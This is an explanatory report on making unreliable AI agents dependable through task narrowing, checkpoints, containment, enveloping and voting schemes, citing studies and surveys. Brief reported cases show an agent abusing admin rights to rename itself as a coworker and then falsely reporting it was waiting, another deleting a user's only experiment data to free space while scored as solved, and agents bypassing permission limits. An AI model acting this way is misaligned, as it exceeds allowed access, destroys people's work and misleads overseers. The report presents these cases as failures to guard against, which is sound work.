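# Redesigning work and software around unreliable AI agents

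## What it means to design around an agent's rare failures

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and reacting to the results. The harness is the software around the model that supplies it with context, runs the tools, tracks the state of the work and schedules checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts the model and harness together as the agent, and its data support that definition. In 26 of 58 failed runs by one team of web-browsing agents, a content filter at the model's provider shut down the coordinating agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

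Many agents now complete most of the tasks they receive. The rare, varied failures that remain form the reliability tail, and they can be very odd. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent used its administrator rights in the company chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its last 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

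Agents make many kinds of mistakes. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and sorted 6,967 mistakes from the first two fields into 78 types. The count is rough because the two language models that sorted them often disagreed about the exact type. The runs also come from benchmarks on which agents often fail outright, so they are better evidence of the range of mistakes than of how often each occurs in commercial use. Still, a developer who fixes one type of mistake will leave most of the others in place.

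Designing around an agent's rare failures means changing the task, the software or the checks, while keeping the same model, so that failures happen less often or do less damage.

### How errors compound

Rare failures matter more as tasks get longer. If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. In *From Determinism to Delegation*, Alenezi (2026) gives the example of a 95% success rate per step, which leaves about a 36% chance of completing 20 steps. Wang and colleagues calculate that at 99% per step, the chance of completing the task falls below one half at 69 steps. At 99.9%, it falls below one half at 693 steps.

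Assuming that errors are independent gives only a baseline, partly because mistakes cluster. In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Alenezi takes such cascades to mean that pⁿ is an upper bound on the chance of success. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that success falls faster with task length than independent errors would predict, and attributes this to correlation between errors.

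The arithmetic does not support the general claim, because for a given average error rate, clustering leaves more runs with no errors. At the two rates above, a run of 28 steps, the average length of these software runs, would be flawless about 43% of the time. If errors were independent, with the same long-run average of about 4.8% per step, only 25% of runs would be flawless. Wang and colleagues are therefore right that dependence can make the chance of a flawless run higher or lower than pⁿ. With a 99% success rate per step and 69 steps, the chance that every step succeeds could in principle lie anywhere between 31% and 99%. The failure rate may also change during a run, and Ord finds in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) that it falls.

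The formula also leaves out the possibility that a run recovers from an error and still succeeds. Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect of recovery with a small model that uses made-up rates. At each step, a run without an error has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. If runs can't recover, about 10% are still going after 100 steps. If a run with an error also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% are still going.

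How often real agents recover from mistakes seems to depend a good deal on their environment. Software agents overlooked their own first mistake in 76% of the cases Rahman and colleagues studied, yet they solved the task 72% of the time because a failing test or an error message revealed what they had missed. Agents doing computer-use tasks usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of them. Both the tasks and the feedback differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either. But the same pattern of failure appeared under all four harnesses the study examined, and it suggests that deployers can make agents more reliable by running them in environments that return clear errors.

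### Changing the model or changing its surroundings

A firm whose agent fails once in a hundred cases can look for a better model or change the conditions in which the current one works. A better model helps on every task and requires no extra effort from the people who work with it. But most firms that use agents do not train them, and they will find it hard to tell when a new model is good enough. Ord points out that two statistical curves fit the same test data about equally well but differ by a factor of twenty in their estimates of the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time. A firm can change the conditions now, for cases it already knows about, and companies that deploy agents already do a good deal of this. These changes create extra work for somebody and usually reduce flexibility.

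The idea is older than language models. The philosopher Luciano Floridi called it enveloping in *Children of the Fourth Revolution* (2011), borrowing the word from robotics, where a robot's envelope is the space it can reach. His standard example is the dishwasher. Engineers built a waterproof box in which spraying hot water is enough, rather than an android that stands at the sink, and people load the box. Car plants do the same on a larger scale by arranging the line so that each part arrives at the same place in the same position, and by keeping people out of the robots' reach.

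Floridi (2019), in *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, explains why enveloping works by distinguishing a task's complexity, the amount of computation it takes, from its difficulty, the amount of skill it takes. Tying a shoelace takes few steps but a lot of dexterity, so machines do it badly. In 2016 Nike avoided the problem with a shoe that tightens itself using a sensor, a motor and cables. Enveloping makes a task less difficult but more complex, and machines handle complexity well. Floridi thinks a driverless shuttle is plausible at an airport, but he doubts that anyone could envelop the route of his village's school bus, with its snow and missing signals. He adds that a more capable machine needs less enveloping.

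Designing around a machine can also burden people. Floridi (2015), in *Present and Foreseeable Future of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that they may end up adapting to the machine, and imagines houses with round walls and long-legged furniture to suit a robot vacuum cleaner. Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, argues that some envelopes are not worth having, such as roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists for the sake of driverless cars. Robbins also shifts from Floridi's question of when machines succeed to the question of when people should accept them. He argues that people can accept a system whose reasoning they cannot follow if they know and can limit its training data, inputs, outputs, function and operating boundaries.

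### The Danish Business Authority

Floridi's idea was only conceptual until *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) described something very similar at the Danish Business Authority, the government office that keeps the country's company register and checks filings for mistakes and fraud. Between 2018 and 2020, the researchers interviewed its data scientists and case workers about eight machine-learning projects. The staff, who had not set out to apply Floridi's idea, needed accurate models and also had to be able to justify decisions to companies and, if necessary, in court.

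The agency first limited the inputs. One model judged whether a document was signed. When an outside evaluator showed it a picture of a wooden toy animal, the model classified the toy as a signed document. The agency then placed a filter in front of the model to stop any image that was not of a paper document. Asatiani and colleagues explain this with requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics that a controller needs at least as many states as the environment it has to deal with. The filter reduced the range of inputs the model had to handle without changing the model.

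The agency controlled training data in a similar way. It refused to use models that keep learning from incoming cases, and accepted that a model "will not become smart until we retrain it", as one team leader put it. Retraining required regular, time-consuming meetings between data scientists and case workers. The models gave a confidence level with each verdict. Case workers could adjust the threshold for some models and "mute" a model whose results had become useless.

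The agency also limited each model's role. It built many small, loosely coupled tools instead of a few large ones, so that a fault in one would not spread to the others. A case worker verified every decision suggested by a customer-facing model. Asatiani and colleagues did not see the agency debate what purposes its models should serve, probably because the law had already settled that.

In return, the agency had a wider choice of models, including a more accurate one that it would otherwise have had to avoid. A neural network reads signatures well, but people cannot see how it reaches its answers. That did not matter here, because a case worker could look at the page and see whether anyone had signed it. Asatiani and colleagues caution that a firm should look hard for a model that people can understand before it builds an envelope around one that they cannot. The same caution applies to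 agents.

The study is good evidence that enveloping is workable in an office. It is weaker evidence that enveloping reduces harm, since the researchers did not compare error rates before and after, measure how many wrong verdicts the case workers caught, or follow the long-term effects. The Danish models also had an easier job than an agent has. They labelled documents, and a wrong label stayed on a screen until somebody read it. An agent may change a database or send a payment before anyone sees the mistake, so its envelope has to cover what it can do as well as what it sees.

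### Four factors of harm

To compare such measures one needs a common account of what they change. The one used here is a working device and does not come from the literature on enveloping. It starts from the standard definition of risk as probability times severity, and splits the probability into parts that a deployer can act on separately. For each kind of case k, let f be the number of cases the agent receives in a given period, e the chance that it errs on one, s the chance that the error escapes every check and takes effect, and c the average cost if it does. Expected harm is then the sum over all kinds of case:

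H = Σₖ fₖ × eₖ × sₖ × cₖ

Suppose a shop's agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month (the figures are invented). Of these, 9,900 are ordinary. The agent errs on 0.5% of them, 20% of those errors go uncaught, and each uncaught error costs $40, for a total of $396. The other 100 requests are unusual. The agent errs on 20% of them, half of those errors go uncaught, and each uncaught error costs $2,000, for a total of $20,000. The agent's overall success rate is 99.3%, but 1% of the requests cause 98% of the losses. Averaging each factor over all requests before multiplying gives a total of about $840 instead of $20,396. Losses therefore have to be calculated separately for each kind of request and then added, and a success rate alone is a poor basis for deciding whether to deploy.

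Each kind of redesign acts mainly on one factor.

| Factor | Redesign that lowers it | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| f, cases the agent receives | Narrowing the task, or limiting the operating domain (the stated conditions in which the agent may run) | Staff take the unusual requests |
| e, chance of an error | Smaller steps, or a better agent interface (the commands, data formats and messages through which the agent sees and changes software) | The order system returns the exact price the customer paid |
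| s, chance that an error escapes | Checkpoints, where work stops until a person, a program or another model has checked it | A manager approves every refund above $500 |
| c, cost of an escaped error | Containment, meaning limits on permissions and reversibility | The shop holds each payment for two days and can cancel it |

Lowering f usually lowers coverage, the share of incoming cases that the agent handles without passing them to a person. Lowering one factor can also raise another. When e falls, a manager who rarely sees an error may start to approve refunds without reading them, which raises s. Expected value calculations also count one loss of $1 million the same as a thousand losses of $1,000, but a small firm would be unwise to treat them as equal.

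### Removed, hidden or moved

An agent's record will often look better after a redesign, but the improvement can mean different things. A redesign removes a failure when the failure can no longer do harm. The Danish filter did this for pictures of toys, as long as it stopped them all. One of the formula's factors for that kind of case is then zero or close to it.

A failure is hidden when it still occurs but nobody counts it. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark checked only whether the project had been built, so it scored the run as solved. Hiding a failure lowers the deployer's estimate of H without changing H.

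A redesign moves a failure when someone or something else now bears it. If the shop hands its 100 unusual refunds to staff, the agent's share of the harm drops from $20,396 to $396 a month. But the staff will make mistakes too. If they err half as often as the agent did, and their errors go uncaught as often and cost as much, the shop still loses $10,396 a month. Less than a twentieth of that loss appears in the agent's own record.

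## How companies constrain the agents they deploy

The Danish agency was one office, and its models only labelled documents. The broadest evidence on agents comes from teams that already use them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who build agents and interviews with 20 teams, conducted between April and November 2025. The survey drew 306 valid responses, but most of the results come from the 86 that described a system in production or a pilot. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as an agent. They could also skip any question, so the number of answers varies a good deal between questions.

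| Question | Result | Number of systems |
|---|---|---|
| Steps the agent takes before a person intervenes | At most ten in 68%, fewer than five in 47% | 60 |
| Main users | Employees in 52%, outside customers in 40%, other software in 7% | 67 |
| How the team evaluates the agent (several answers allowed) | People in 74%, another model in 52% | 31 |
| Hardest challenge | Core technical performance in 38% | 29 |
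| Does the agent follow a fixed workflow? | Yes in 16 | 20 (interviews) |

These samples are small. Even if the 60 systems in the first row were a random sample, the true share that run at most ten steps could be anywhere from about 56% to 79%.

A step here is a single action, such as a call to the model or a tool. Teams have good reason to keep runs short, because errors compound. But the survey asked about steps within one subtask, and some of the interviewed teams ran workflows with more than 20 subtasks. An agent that stops every ten steps may still complete a long job, with a person checking on it many times.

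In a fixed workflow, developers set each subtask's goal and expected output in advance, and the agent decides only how to complete the subtask. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely. That agent worked in a sandbox, an environment cut off from live systems, and automated tests checked its final output.

### Insurance approvals and incident response

One of the interviewed teams built an agent that helps nurses with insurance authorisations, the approvals an insurer gives before it pays for care. In simplified form, the agent follows a fixed order. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then looks for risks. During the last step, it can decide that a case needs a person's attention.

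In this last arrangement, the agent itself decides whether to call for help, so it will not flag a case if it has missed the risk. The nurse's own reading of the result is then the only check left.

Another team built an agent for site reliability engineers, who keep online services running and respond when something breaks. The agent diagnoses the fault, writes a bug report and proposes a plan of action. It has read-only access to the running system, so it cannot make an outage worse by itself. An engineer carries out the plan, and a wrong diagnosis can still waste the engineer's time during an outage.

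Agents like these save time even though a person takes the last step. Interviewees told Pan and colleagues that using an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times faster than giving the task to a colleague, especially when the team is short of staff. Fifteen of the 20 teams could tolerate such delays, which also leave time for a person to check the work. Teams that build voice agents cannot, because callers will not wait while a supervisor reads the answer.

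### How unreliable agents reach production

Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main obstacle to building agents, yet every system they studied was already in use. Only 11 of 29 respondents ranked "core technical performance" first, and that category also covers speed and scale, so the ranking alone is weak evidence. But the interviews support the same conclusion, and they show that teams were able to ship these systems by limiting what an unreliable agent could do.

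Six of the interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access. Three used sandboxes or simulated environments. In one of these, an agent that moves code to newer software versions tests its changes in a mirrored copy of the system, and the changes go live only after they pass. Another team wrapped its production tools in a layer of commands that hides how the tools work and exposes only what the agent may use. Another gave the agent the same access rights as the person using it, but was still struggling to enforce those limits because an agent can bypass them when its tools and documents carry conflicting permissions.

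In the formula for expected harm, these measures mainly lower c, the harm done by an error that takes effect. The people who read the output lower s, the chance that an error goes uncaught. The measures don't make the model much less likely to err, but when c and s are lower, an agent with a mediocre error rate can be safe enough to use.

Many firms also deploy agents to their own employees first, because mistakes stay inside the company and a colleague can take over. Starting internally helps but is not essential, since 15 of the 20 interviewed teams served outside business customers. Most of the systems had users who knew the subject well enough to recognise a wrong answer.

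It is less clear whether the constrained agents do better than what they replaced. Of 66 respondents, 73% named higher productivity as a benefit, but only 39% of teams had explicitly compared their agent with an alternative, such as existing software or people doing the work. Many of the reported gains may therefore be impressions rather than measured results.

Designing around a weak model also makes a firm dependent on it, which can delay the move to a stronger one. Some teams told Pan and colleagues that their harness and tests relied on how an older model behaved, and that a sudden switch to a newer one could make the output worse. These teams ran both models side by side. Further training on company data adds to the problem because the results may not carry over to the next model. Of the 20 teams, 14 avoided such training.

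### Levels of use in twelve companies

*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) looks more closely at software development. The researchers interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies and placed each company on a six-level scale based on the most advanced practice in its regular work. They recorded any experiments the companies were running separately.

| Level | Meaning | Companies |
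|---|---|---|
| 0, individual use | Employees use AI tools that the company has not provided | 0 |
| 1, AI assistants | The company provides assistants, including some light use of agents | 7 |
| 2, task agents | Agents own specific, bounded tasks, such as reviewing code | 4 |
| 3, collaborative AI | Agents pass subtasks to one another across phases of development, and people direct them | 1 |
| 4, system builders | Agents produce complete software from a general description | 0 |
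| 5, self-optimising AI | Agents monitor, repair and rebuild software by themselves | 0 |

At Level 2, people, tests or other safeguards checked the agents' output before it went further, and no participant described an agent that completed a whole stage of development alone. The Level 3 company had a single cloud platform and little legacy software to work around, but people there still had to judge whether the output did what it was meant to do.

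In four of the 12 companies, agents did more in experiments than in regular work. One safety-regulated company had built a group of agents that broke malfunction scenarios into parts, rated their severity and drafted a table of requirements, leaving only the final evaluation to a person. The company could not use the system for safety-related work, which requires documented limits on a tool's behaviour. Nobody could state such limits for a system whose answers vary, and a higher average success rate would not have changed that.

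Another company avoided using AI to write embedded code, the software inside physical devices, because the code was hard to review and debug. One participant thought it unfair to compare agents with developers, since "the agents do not have all the information". That information is often scattered across departments or cannot leave the company's premises. If it cannot leave, the company may have to run smaller local models, which are less capable.

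Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues conclude that agents are held back because they lack information and because companies have no automatic way to confirm that the output matches the intent. For now, people do this checking, but it gets harder as agents produce more. The study relies on what participants reported, and four of the large companies had only one participant each, who may not have known what other departments were doing.

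### Surveys from 2026

Agents have spread quickly since Pan and colleagues finished their interviews. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April 2026, found that 59% used agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier. Yet 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own, and 60% blocked them from making unapproved changes to systems. The growth seems to be mostly in large firms. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, up from 27% in 2025. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

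The technology outlet VentureBeat asked its readers and panel members whether they let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August, 56% of respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents either allowed this for some changes or were building towards it within a year, down from 75% in July. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42% over the same period.

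Company policy probably did not change so much in a month. The two surveys reached different, self-selected groups, and although the fall also appeared among final purchasing decision-makers alone, that does not make either group representative. The August answers are more useful as a snapshot than as evidence of a trend. About a third of organisations with autonomous agents already let some low-risk changes through without review. Of the respondents whose organisations test agents before release, 61% had seen at least one agent or language-model feature pass its tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year. That is a good reason to keep a person involved, though a firm with many agents could easily have one such failure even if failures are rare.

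Other evidence suggests that companies constrain their AI less. In *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, Pogorelec (2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with over $500 million in revenue. More than half said their AI could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval. This is weak evidence about language-model agents in particular, because the figure was 59% for chatbots and virtual agents and nearly as high, 56%, for robotic process automation. That is older software that repeats scripted office tasks and exists largely to run unattended. The respondents were also reporting what they believed their teams used.

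The same survey gives a reason to doubt reports of human oversight, including those above. Forty-five percent of respondents believed their staff used AI output without checking whether it was accurate or suitable, so a firm may require a person to approve an agent's work and still get very little checking.

### Why firms hold agents back

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, suggest that the ten-step finding reflects "genuine capability limitations". They gave models 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online shop, with no cap on the number of tool calls, and even the best model of December 2025 failed about 40% of them. Those models clearly needed supervision for that job, but the result does not show why the firms in the earlier study limited their agents.

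Pan and colleagues recruited through events at Berkeley, professional networks and social media, and chose systems that had reached users. Without data on the projects that firms abandoned, we can't tell whether short runs and fixed workflows helped systems reach users, since the abandoned projects may have used them too. Pan and colleagues found that runs were longer when they included prototypes and research systems, and they infer that teams tighten the limits before release. But the same pattern would appear if long-running prototypes never got released.

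The data are also old. Interviewees named models from 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which much stronger models have since replaced. The 2026 surveys covered approval rather than the number of steps, so they cannot directly update the ten-step figure.

Firms also limit agents for practical reasons. The interviewed teams capped the number of steps agents could take, partly to control running costs and delays, and about 20% of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had constrained their use of AI.

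Law and liability also limit how much autonomy companies give agents. Safin and Balta (2026) note in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that compliance rules require more human involvement as an agent's actions become more consequential. In an IBM and Oxford Economics survey of 1,667 senior executives between April and June 2026, 75% said governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action (EconoTimes, *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions*). *Bounded Autonomy*, a weaker source from the software-review company G2, reports that 54% of respondents named risk and liability as the main constraint on autonomy.

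The developers in *Measuring Agents in Production*, by contrast, ranked compliance and user trust fourth out of five challenges. This may be partly because developers deal with technical faults, while executives deal with regulators and lawyers. The limits placed on agents may also have already addressed these concerns, because an agent that can only read and advise raises fewer legal questions than one that acts.

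Old software can itself be an obstacle. In *How to Build Reliable AI Agents*, Sharma and Hegde describe an agent that the software company Salesforce built to reduce wasted computing capacity. The settings it had to change were spread across several systems that could override one another, and even experienced engineers often had to investigate which setting was in force. Stronger models, longer prompts and reviewer agents did not make the results consistent. The engineers finally had the agent map the settings, gave the calculation to a conventional optimisation program, and accepted a change only if it passed automated checks. This is the company's own account and gives no error rates, but the difficulty it describes would have remained with a much better model.

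These reasons overlap, since a rule that requires human approval exists partly because agents make mistakes. Regulators might eventually relax the rule if agents became more reliable, but a company would still have to clean up its settings and gather its scattered documents. Some firms could therefore lift their limits by doing that work, without a better model, while others will have to keep theirs long after the model has improved.

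## Narrowing the task and splitting it into small steps

A firm that doesn't want to wait for a better model must first decide how much of the job to give the agent. It can narrow the task so that the agent makes fewer kinds of decision, as most of the interviewed teams did with fixed workflows. It can also split the work into steps small enough to check or repeat one at a time. Researchers have split tasks much further than firms have, and one of their systems made more than a million correct moves in a row.

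### Choosing a narrower task

An agent that handles refunds could read a customer's message and decide what to look up, which claims to accept and how much to pay. In a narrower version, developers fix the sequence of steps. A program finds the order and checks the date. The model then reads the message and picks a reason, such as "damaged" or "late", from a list. Finally, the program looks up the rule for that reason and calculates the refund. The model makes only one decision, and the developers know every answer it can give in advance.

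The aim is to use ordinary software wherever people can write down rules, and a model only where the input is too irregular for them. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) applies this to the reviews that organisations hold before letting a proposal go ahead. Code applies the fixed policy, while an agent can search the evidence for relevant facts and investigate inconsistencies. The experiment started from facts already in structured form, so it doesn't show how well agents do this work.

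*LLM-ADAM* (2026) describes a pipeline of this kind that checks 3D-printing files for faults before printing. One model call extracts the settings from the file, and another turns the documentation into allowed ranges. A program then calculates how far each setting falls outside its range, and a final model call gives the verdict. On 40 files, the pipeline was much more accurate than a single model doing everything at once. The single model saw only a shortened file and none of the reference ranges, so the missing information may explain some of the gap. But a developer can trace a wrong verdict from the pipeline to the stage that caused it, which is hard to do with one large call.

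It also helps to end each step with a result that is easy to check, such as a total that must match an invoice or an order number that must exist. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives a formula for how much a check improves accuracy. If the check's mistakes are independent of the model's, the check multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by the rate at which it accepts right answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1, and a check accepts 99% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The odds become 9 × 99/5, or about 178 to 1, so 99.4% of accepted answers are right. A later section covers who or what should do the checking.

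Without such checks, splitting a task may not help, because errors compound across steps. Splitting helps when it makes each step easier, for example by giving the model less to read, or when it makes it possible to check or repeat a step.

### What a fixed sequence gives up

Some cases will not fit a fixed sequence of steps. A customer may want a refund for a gift that somebody else bought partly with a voucher, when no refund reason on the list applies. An agent that chooses its own steps might work out what to do. In a fixed workflow, the model has to pick the nearest reason unless the developers have added a way to send the case to a person. Without one, the mistake looks like an ordinary refund and nobody records it as an error.

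An exit lowers coverage, and a model that decides which cases should take it will miss some. In the refund example from the first section, the 100 unusual requests a month cost an average of $200 each in expected losses. If the model catches 90 of them, the ten it misses still cost about $2,000, five times as much as all 9,900 ordinary requests. Before building anything, a firm can estimate how many cases will need the exit by running last year's cases through the proposed sequence and counting those that don't fit.

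A fixed sequence can also make it harder to recover from mistakes. An agent that receives the whole case at each step may notice that an earlier answer was wrong, but one that receives only the previous answer has to treat it as fact. Smaller steps make this worse because the agent has less information at each one.

### MAKER's million moves

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) splits the Towers of Hanoi puzzle into the smallest possible steps. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models of 2025 usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost completely with larger stacks. The paper's system, MAKER, solved it with 20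 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without making a mistake. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning.

In MAKER, each model call produces only one move. The call receives the rules, the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. The input leaves out the rest of the history, so a long record cannot interfere with the model's output.

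The system then puts the same question to the model repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Requiring a lead is more efficient than taking a fixed number of votes, because the system can stop early when the answers agree and continue when they don't.

Before counting votes, MAKER also discards suspicious responses, meaning those in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and asks again. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one very long response, the model made an early mistake about which disks it could move and then reasoned in circles until it ran out of space.

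Long responses were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate. It had a larger effect on repeated errors at the same step. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the whole puzzle. The researchers found many more such steps when they kept long responses and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding both kinds reduced the number.

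### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, votes are independent, and every wrong vote is for the same wrong answer. The chance that the right answer is the first to lead by k is then

P(step) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With one step per call, a task of s steps succeeds only if every step does, so

P(task) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

For p = 0.99 and a million steps, the results are:

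| Required lead, k | Chance of a wrong decision at one step | Chance that all million steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | About 1 in 970,000 | 36% |
| 4 | About 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer, so the task can be about 99 times longer with the same chance of success. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. The total number of votes is the number of steps multiplied by the votes per step, so it grows as s ln s. Going from a million steps to 99 million raises the required lead from four to five and the votes per step by about a quarter.

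Voting is affordable only because the steps are so small. If each call had to make 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, it would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts, and voting would take an enormous number of calls before enough answers matched. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

They used the same arithmetic to plan the run. They measured each model's error rate on a sample of steps, calculated the lead it would need for a 95% chance of success, and compared the total costs. GPT-4.1 mini was the cheapest proprietary model overall, even though one of the others cost less per token and another made fewer mistakes. A firm with a labelled sample of its own cases could choose a model in the same way.

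In the full run, which required a lead of three votes, nearly all steps were settled within the first few votes, but one needed 18. In the wrong answers published for that step, the model read one of the stacks from the wrong end and so moved the wrong disk. The right answer eventually won, but the formula does not account for steps where the model keeps making the same misreading.

### What the puzzle made easy

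In every prompt, the researchers gave the model the strategy, which was to alternate between moving the smallest disk and making the only other legal move. The run therefore shows that a model can carry out a plan for a very long time, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can devise one.

Each step also had one right answer in an exact form, so a program could count votes by checking whether answers were identical. A letter to a customer, by contrast, has many acceptable versions, and deciding which ones agree takes another judgment that can be wrong. The model's errors were also nearly independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled steps, it got no step wrong both times.

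A short program can also solve the Towers of Hanoi. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and say they chose the puzzle to study long tasks. But it limits what a firm can learn from the result, because a step with rules this clear should usually be code. Voting is more useful for steps where only a model can read the input but there is one right answer, such as choosing the reason for a refund.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers had the model make the plan as well. Some agents proposed ways to break up a multiplication problem and others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system correctly multiplied two five-digit numbers every time and two six-digit numbers 95% of the time. But there are well-known methods for breaking up multiplication, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can split into small enough steps.

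### When more votes make things worse

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested one-step calls with voting on a different puzzle, Checkers Jumping. Red and blue checkers start at opposite ends of a row with one empty cell between them, and must swap sides by sliding and jumping. With 13 checkers of each colour, this takes 195 moves, far fewer than MAKER's million. The prompt again supplied a winning strategy. Yet OpenAI's o4-mini, with a required lead of three votes, failed in all 50 runs.

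Most steps caused almost no errors, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time. It usually chose the right move but wrote down the new position incorrectly. When a red checker joined a long row of red checkers, o4-mini tended to leave one out, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Each disk in the Towers of Hanoi has its own number, which makes this kind of mistake less likely.

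On steps like these, voting makes the error more likely. If p is 0.4 and the wrong votes all agree, the formula gives a 23% chance of choosing the right answer with a lead of three votes and a 2% chance with a lead of ten. Aksu's analysis shows more generally that, in a choice between two answers, adding votes makes a correct decision more likely when p is above one half and less likely when it is below.

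An average error rate can hide this. Suppose a model always gets 194 of the 195 steps right but has p = 0.4 on the other. Its average accuracy is 99.7%. If every step had that accuracy, a lead of three would make success almost certain, but with the same lead this model succeeds only 23% of the time.

The threshold of one half applies only when the wrong votes agree. If 40% of votes are right and the rest are split evenly among three wrong answers, the right answer still gets twice as many votes as any other. More generally, as one model votes more times on each question, its accuracy approaches the share of questions for which its most common answer is right (*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, 2026). A firm can estimate that share by asking the model each question in a labelled sample about 50 times.

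The comparison with MAKER isn't exact, because Pushkin and Abbé didn't discard suspicious responses. They doubt that discarding them would help when a model is confidently wrong, but they didn't test this.

### Looking a few moves ahead

The remedy, a system called LEAD, restores some of the context around each step. It first prompts the model for the next move several times, once for every checker of one colour, and accepts the answer if all the responses agree. If they differ, it prompts the model to write out the next eight moves, starting from the current position and also from the position one move earlier. It discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made. Each remaining sequence counts as a vote on the next move, and voting continues until one answer leads by three votes.

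This works because some steps are hard only when the model starts from them. In one puzzle, GPT-5.2 got the hardest step right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier. Pooling votes from different starting points can raise the right answer's share back above half.

| Model | Checkers of each colour | Moves | One-step calls with voting | LEAD |
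|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 224 | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 255 | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 288 | 0% | 60% |

With voting alone, GPT-5.2 never solved the puzzle with 15 checkers of each colour but solved the longer one with 16 almost every time. Whether the puzzle had a hard step mattered more than the number of moves. LEAD did better than voting alone in most cases but worse on one that voting had already solved. It also used more tokens. For o4-mini with 13 checkers, it used about 7 million per attempt, nearly five times as many as voting, and for GPT-5.2 with 17, it used 21 times as many as voting.

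LEAD can also miss mistakes because it looks ahead only when the first answers disagree. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, all 17 first answers will be wrong about 42% of the time, and the system will accept the mistake. Pushkin and Abbé had this problem on the largest puzzles for GPT-5.2 and Qwen, and raised the number of first answers to 70. At a 95% error rate, that cuts the chance of a unanimous mistake to about 3%. More answers wouldn't help with a step the model always gets wrong.

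### Tests on business tasks

The evidence from business tasks is much thinner. In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, Santos (2026) ran a small but careful test on value-added tax for sales between countries. Each case takes five decisions: the type of goods or service, the country whose tax applies, the rate, any exemption, and whether the buyer accounts for the tax instead of the seller. Santos kept the model and tools the same, divided these decisions among one, two, three or five workers under a coordinating program, and compared the results with those of a single agent without a coordinator. Each arrangement handled 40 invented cases five times.

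| Arrangement | Correct | Correct after Santos inserted a false record |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no coordinator | 75.5% | 56% |
| One worker | 72% | 40.5% |
| Two workers | 83% | 34.5% |
| Three workers | 83% | 34.5% |
| Five workers | 77% | 31% |

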